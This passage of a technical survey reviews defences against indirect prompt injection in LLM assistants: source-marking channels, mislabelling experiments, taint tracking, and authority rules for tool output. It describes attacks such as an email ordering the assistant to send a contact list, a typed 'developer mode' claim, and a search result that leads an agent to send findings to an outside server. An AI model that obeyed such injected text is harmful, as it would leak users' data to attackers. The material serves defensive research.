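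With a separate control input, the email couldn't change the operator's marks. But Castillo and colleagues' input carries concepts, so nothing in it identifies the email as outside material. The order in the email could still succeed if the vocabulary has no feature for the forbidden action, or if the operator leaves part of the signal to the model's own prediction, which depends on the email. The input may also be a poor fit for tool calls, because each signal describes about two sentences of conversation, while a call to the mail tool may take only a line.

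### One training set, several kinds of mark

Penman trained several defences for the same 9-billion-parameter model on the same data. Some used in-text marks and LoRA, whose extra weights change how the model processes all text. The others changed only the vectors of marked tokens. The first column of figures gives the share of harmless extra requests in the trusted instruction, which the model should obey, that it still carried out. The other two columns give attack success rates.

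| Defence | Trusted requests carried out | TensorTrust hijacking | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| LoRA, no mark | 63.8% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| LoRA, ordinary text as delimiters | 80.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| LoRA, new special tokens | 68.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed vector for each layer | 92.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% |
| Adapters | 93.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

In-text tokens stopped these attacks about as well as the vectors did, but the models with in-text tokens became reluctant to carry out legitimate requests. This could come from the LoRA training as much as from the kind of mark, because the other two designs don't change how the original model processes unmarked text. Training only the embeddings of new special tokens on this data, with everything else frozen, would give a cleaner comparison.

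The attacks also never forged the in-text marks, which favours the defences that use them. Penman, the preprint's sole author, corrected grading errors in two benchmarks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in other papers.

### Advantages of control through text

In-text markers require no change to the architecture, and they are often the only option for developers who use a hosted model, because its interface accepts messages but not vectors. Text can also express instructions that a fixed set of source labels cannot. For example, a user can tell the assistant to trust the dates in an email but ignore its requests, except for anything about invoice 112.

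In Penman's experiments, which mark text through a separate channel, adapters can attach an instruction to one span, such as answering that part of a message in Spanish, and several marks can overlap on the same tokens. One version takes a description of the mark as an extra input, so in principle it could accept descriptions it wasn't trained on. Given such a description, the model could find the marked text, but it didn't learn the new behaviour. Written instructions don't have this limit and also combine more easily. In Radevski and colleagues' test with four behaviours at once, a model complied more often with written instructions than with learned tokens.

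### Labels that no text can forge

The main argument for a channel outside the text is that an attacker can't write to it by typing. *Coordinate Attention*, an untested proposal on a personal website, argues that someone can type a claim that developer mode is now on, but can't give that sentence the label of a real system prompt.

The proposal would let labels affect attention only through a gate that can only lower a token's score, so a trusted label could never make an irrelevant passage seem relevant. The drawback is that the system prompt would have to draw attention through its content alone, because its high rank could not raise its score.

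None of this prevents an attack that works without impersonation, such as the optimised attacks on Penman's adapters.

### Wrong labels

Even if nobody can forge a label, the application can assign the wrong one. If a user copies a supplier's email into a message, the application will probably label the whole message as user text. Tool output poses a similar problem because one result can contain both fields that the system maintains and text that strangers wrote. *Coordinate Attention* acknowledges that a separate channel can't recover a source that the application doesn't know, or that someone forged before the text arrived.

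Wu and colleagues tested what happens when an application makes this kind of mistake. They took their trained Llama-3-8B models and gave one part of the input the wrong source vector. These are the success rates of a simple injected instruction:

| Source vectors | Ordinary chats | With system-prompt examples | With conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.8% | 22.1% | 13.0% |
| Outside data labelled as user | 23.6% | 28.4% | 23.1% |
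| System prompt labelled as user | 23.1% | 24.5% | 14.4% |
| Model trained without vectors | 35.6% | 38.5% | 16.4% |

The columns represent the three training datasets. Labelling outside data as user text raised the attack success rate by 6 to 10 points. The first two models still resisted attacks better than models without vectors. The third, which had learned to rank instructions by source, did worse than its counterpart without vectors, perhaps because it relied more on the labels.

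A developer who checks only the quality of replies would probably miss an email wrongly labelled as user text. On normal requests, labelling the data this way lowered the win rate by at most 1.3 points. Wu and colleagues suggest the drop was small because some training examples hadn't separated the user's request from the data. The developer would notice the same error on the system prompt, where it lowered the win rate by 12 to 15 points, even though it affected attacks less.

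The tests cover only mild mistakes and one simple attack. Giving outside data the system's vector could do much more damage, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Untrusted content in the assistant's own words

Labels on input also stop showing where content came from once the model rewrites it. Suppose the assistant's summary mentions that the supplier would like the contact list. In the next turn, that sentence carries the assistant's label because it is part of the assistant's earlier output.

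Zhang and colleagues rank the model's output above the user's text. With their attention penalty set to 10, a token in the email gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of an equally relevant user token, but the same words in the model's summary get no penalty. Penman's adapters don't edit tokens the model generates, so the summary would be unmarked there too. Chat templates put the summary after an assistant marker, with the same result. Wu and colleagues trained only on single-turn conversations, so their training data contained no earlier replies.

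Software security has an old method for this problem, called taint tracking, in which a program's output inherits labels from its inputs. The simplest rule gives a reply the lowest trust level of anything the model read. If $\ell(x_i)$ is the trust level of input $x_i$, the reply $y$ gets

$$\ell(y)=\min_i \ell(x_i).$$

This rule never loses track of an untrusted source, but it marks far too much text as untrusted, a problem known as label creep. After the assistant reads one email, everything it writes would be marked untrusted, even an answer to an unrelated question from the user. A rule against sending messages based on untrusted text would then block nearly every message.

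To reduce it, a program has to find out which inputs a reply actually used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, studied model calls in open-source software and found that 12 to 14% of the inputs didn't influence the output. Their method runs the finished prompt and reply through the model once and records how much attention the positions that predict the reply pay to each input. For an input that occupies positions $S$, the attention from position $t$ in one head is

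$$m_t(S)=\sum_{i\in S}a_{ti},$$

where $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight on position $i$. Only attention can carry an input's content to the reply, but a model also attends to inputs it doesn't use, so Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell use from mere attention. They then set its threshold so that it should miss about 1% of the inputs that a reply used. At that setting, it removed 44 to 66% of the unnecessary labels.

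In an agent, the method removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past a rule against acting on untrusted text. However, the 1% is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the calls used to set the threshold. Attackers have reason to write text unlike those examples. Xu and colleagues also prove that an input can determine the output while getting very little attention, so low attention doesn't guarantee that an input is harmless.

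### Influence that leaves no trace in the text

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three ways agents lose track of sources. An agent may paraphrase a document until none of its original phrases remain. A document may also change which tool the agent calls without contributing any words to the call. In one test case, a false procedure in a search result leads the agent to send its findings to an outside server. An agent may also store a document in memory and use it days later in another session, after the label is gone.

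NeuroTaint examines the log of an agent's finished run. It compares meanings to find paraphrases, and keeps source records with anything the agent stores. It detects influence on a decision by removing the suspect source or replacing it with neutral content, then testing whether the agent would still have taken the action. On 400 scenarios, it reached an F1 score (which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real cases found) of 0.928. An earlier system called FIDES scored 0.522.

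The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the three problems that NeuroTaint addresses. FIDES also has a different purpose. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), it enforces confidentiality and integrity labels while the agent runs, whereas NeuroTaint works offline and can only report an email after the agent has sent it. The survey also describes CaMeL, which separates an agent's control flow from its data flow and restricts how outside data can affect the agent's behaviour.

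Each method misses some cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover cases where data influences which steps a program takes. NeuroTaint's removal test could miss an instruction repeated in two emails, since removing only one might change nothing. When the same content appeared twice in Xu and colleagues' experiments, a method that removed one input at a time did little better than chance at identifying the inputs used.

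### Source and authority

Knowing the source of every piece of text isn't enough to determine which instructions an assistant should follow. Users often want it to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a repair manual. A system prompt may also require it to obey a tool. *IH-Benchmark* gives the example of an authenticated permission checker whose decision the assistant must respect before carrying out a user's request. The checker has authority because the system prompt delegated it. A web page supposedly containing the same decision has no such authority, though both may reach the model as tool output.

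According to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), trusting a source doesn't authorise every instruction in it, because the user's task and the governing policy still limit the authority delegated to it. A coding agent can follow a trusted repair manual's instructions about which test to run, but it shouldn't follow an instruction in the manual to publish the source code.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates two questions that a source label tends to merge: whether every input that acted as an instruction came from an authorised source, and whether the resulting action serves the user's purpose. In its example, a user asks an assistant to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains a line about which payment card to use. If the assistant uses that card, it has followed an instruction from an unauthorised source, even if the order is otherwise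 what the user wanted. The framework counts a case as indirect prompt injection only if it fails both tests. A rule based only on sources would be too strict here, because the list of ingredients also comes from the recipe page and the user wants the assistant to follow it.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) makes authority depend on the fact in question. Its system, AuthorityFlow, divides tool output into spans and uses the user's task to decide which facts each span may determine. It writes $A_T(r,f)=1$ if source $r$ may supply fact $f$ in task $T$. For the supplier's email, the values could be:

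| Fact | May the email determine it? |
|---|---|
| The new day of the meeting | Yes |
| Which messages the assistant sends | No |
| Who receives the contact list | No |

The system fixes these permissions before the model chooses the details of a tool call, so text in the email can't create an exception afterwards. The table also shows that one label per token isn't enough, because the email has authority over only one of the facts, and which facts it has authority over would change with the task. An application could state such permissions in the prompt, where the model might misapply them, or check them in a separate program after the model proposes an action.

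### False information without an order

An email can also do harm without containing any instruction. Suppose a thief wrote the supplier's message, which gives a new bank account for future invoices. The source label is correct, the message contains no instruction that the model should ignore, and the user asked for a summary of it. Even a model that separates instructions from data perfectly would pass on the account number.

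*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) notes that the developers of a defence that hides untrusted parts of web pages explicitly excluded such cases from its scope. Permissions for individual facts help when someone has identified the facts that matter. For example, a company could require account numbers to come from its own records, so that an email could report a change but not make one. The harmful content may also be spread over several messages that each look harmless, so no single span would arouse suspicion.

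*Delegation Without Trust* proposes limits on what an agent may do and on whose authority it may act. These limits don't depend on the model. Such a limit could stop the assistant from sending the contact list to an unknown address, no matter how the email had misled it, but it wouldn't correct a wrong meeting day in the summary.
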